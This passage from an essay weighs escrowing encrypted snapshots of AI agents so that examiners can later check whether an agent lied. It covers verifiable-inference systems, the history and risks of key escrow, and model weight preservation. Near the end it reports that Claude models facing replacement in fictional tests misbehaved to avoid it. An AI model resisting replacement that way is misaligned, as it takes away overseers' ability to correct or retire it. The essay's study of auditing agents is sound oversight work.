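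The method requires honest computers to get identical results, but ordinary graphics processors often don't, because they add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues force the same order on all of them, which adds about 60 percent overhead when running or training a small Llama model. Yao and colleagues instead allow small differences, up to limits measured in advance for each operation. Their system adds only 0.3 percent to the running time of an 8-billion-weight model. Disputes about four models took 11 to 13 rounds of halving, and the challenger's total work was 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once. None of the attacks that Yao and colleagues designed got past the limits.

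Neither system would keep Turin's secrets, because the referee in the first has access to the model's initial weights and training data, and the second is designed mainly for models whose weights are public.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to snapshot escrow. An operator runs a model, encrypts the request and the answer, and publishes the encrypted record with a signed receipt. The answer becomes final unless someone challenges it before a deadline. After a challenge, a committee of verifiers starts up enclaves, and custodians release their shares of the key only to enclaves running the approved program. Each enclave decrypts the record, runs the request again and compares the two answers byte by byte. If at least two thirds of the committee find a match, the answer stands. Otherwise, the operator loses money it had deposited.

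The enclaves rebuild a single key that opens all of the application's records, so one compromised enclave could expose undisputed records too. For minds, it would be safer to use threshold encryption on each copy separately. The committee also has an easier task than a hospital's examiners would, because it only checks whether two strings of bytes match, while the examiners would need interpretation to judge whether an agent meant its promise.

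Exact re-running would still help those examiners. If they have the agent's starting state and everything it received, they can regenerate its activations at the moment it made the promise, so the escrow doesn't have to store the activations.

### What happened to key escrow

In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. Each call carried a field of data that police needed to identify the chip and recover the key for that call, and the receiving chip would not work unless the field passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a caller could try random fields until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but the field would be useless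 to police. Sealing a harmless copy of a mind in place of the real one would defeat a snapshot scheme in the same way. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1996.

Officials then proposed that private companies hold the keys. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued that what police wanted differed from what users needed. A business might want a spare key to its stored files, but it has no use for a spare key to a phone call, because it can call again. Police wanted access to both within two hours, day or night, without the user's knowledge. Meeting those demands would require a vast system that nobody knew how to secure, with many employees who could be bribed and stores of keys that would attract thieves.

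Many of the same experts returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). By then, good messaging systems deleted each key soon after use, so that a thief who broke in couldn't read earlier messages. The paper argued that guaranteed access for police would undo this protection and add complexity, which makes security flaws more likely. It also warned that if companies gave access to one government, others would demand it. As a precedent, it cited Vodafone Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 used the network's wiretapping features to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

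A larger case came to light in 2024, when American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers had also taken call records and some private communications of people in government and politics. That December, the US cybersecurity agency advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys on users' devices.

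Britain meanwhile moved against that kind of encryption. In early 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to iCloud data on customers' devices. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but doesn't itself authorize surveillance. The company may not disclose the notice without permission. The first notice reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain and went to court.

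In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, newspapers were reporting a second order, limited to British users. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, said the limit made it no better. Apple's first case ended after what the judges call a change of circumstances (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), and Apple brought another in July 2026. On November 19, against the government's wishes, the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They haven't yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government argues that judges can already authorize searches of homes, parcels and cars, and that "the online world is no different" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

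Custodians of snapshots would already be able to open private data, an ability that Britain wants Apple to maintain. A government would need only a warrant and a gag order to use it, and Turin might never learn that anyone had opened its agent's snapshot.

### Designs that resist abuse

Some cryptographers think that better designs could answer part of this criticism. In 2018 Stefan Savage proposed that a phone store its own unlocking code and release it only to someone who has physically held the phone for a set period, such as 72 hours. Police could still open a phone they had seized, but nobody could search millions of phones remotely or in secret. Snapshots could work in a similar way if Turin kept the encrypted copy and the custodians held only the key, since a thief would need both. Turin could destroy the copy, so the agreement should say that Turin loses the dispute if the copy is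 missing.

Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer went further in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021). They tried to make access to messages mathematically impossible without a public record of it, even if officials misbehave. Fairly standard tools were enough for messages sent after a warrant, but they found evidence that messages sent before one would require extractable witness encryption, an extremely powerful tool that nobody has made practical. A snapshot is always taken before the dispute in which it is opened, so for now snapshot escrow has to rely on custodians' honesty.

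Partial escrow makes each opening expensive. If the custodians hold all but 40 bits of a key, opening a copy takes up to 2<sup>40</sup> guesses, about a trillion, even with their help. In 2018 Charles Wright and Mayank Varia suggested setting the amount of computation so that each message would cost between $1,000 and $1 million to read. At $1,000 a copy, a court could afford to open one to settle a dispute, but opening a million would cost a billion dollars. This protects a population better than any one member, because a thief might gladly pay $1,000 for a valuable mind. The price also falls as computers improve.

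### Minds are worth more than keys

A stolen key reveals what its owner wrote or said, but someone who stole a snapshot could run it, ask it anything, and restart it whenever it refused to answer. They could rehearse a negotiation against it repeatedly before meeting the original, or torture it, if the copy can suffer. People can replace a stolen key within minutes, but an agent can't easily replace its character and memories. The experts' warning about storing keys therefore applies even more strongly to storing snapshots.

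Their other objections apply less. They were mostly criticizing systems that governments would impose on everyone, whereas Turin can choose whether to take part, which promises to cover and who holds the shares. Unraveling could still make taking part compulsory in practice. Turin would know about any opening under the agreement, and a dispute over a few pallets can wait two weeks. If only its loading-dock agent is in escrow, a thief would get very little, though Turin's partners may ask it to put more in escrow as the stakes rise.

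Some developers already preserve model weights, which are part of what a snapshot would need. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests. It also hopes that preservation will make retirement less threatening to models, because in some tests with fictional scenarios, Claude models facing replacement misbehaved to avoid it. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process under these commitments, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and it remains available to paying users.

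Many customers' agents share the same weights, so the weights alone can't show whether Turin's agent lied. Examiners could rebuild the agent from the preserved weights and a small sealed file of its notes and inputs. They would need to know that the developer had kept the right weights, so the developer could publish a hash of them at release, have an auditor confirm that it matches the model customers use, and prove from time to time that it still holds the weights. Custodians could then destroy the key to Turin's file on schedule while the developer kept the weights indefinitely.
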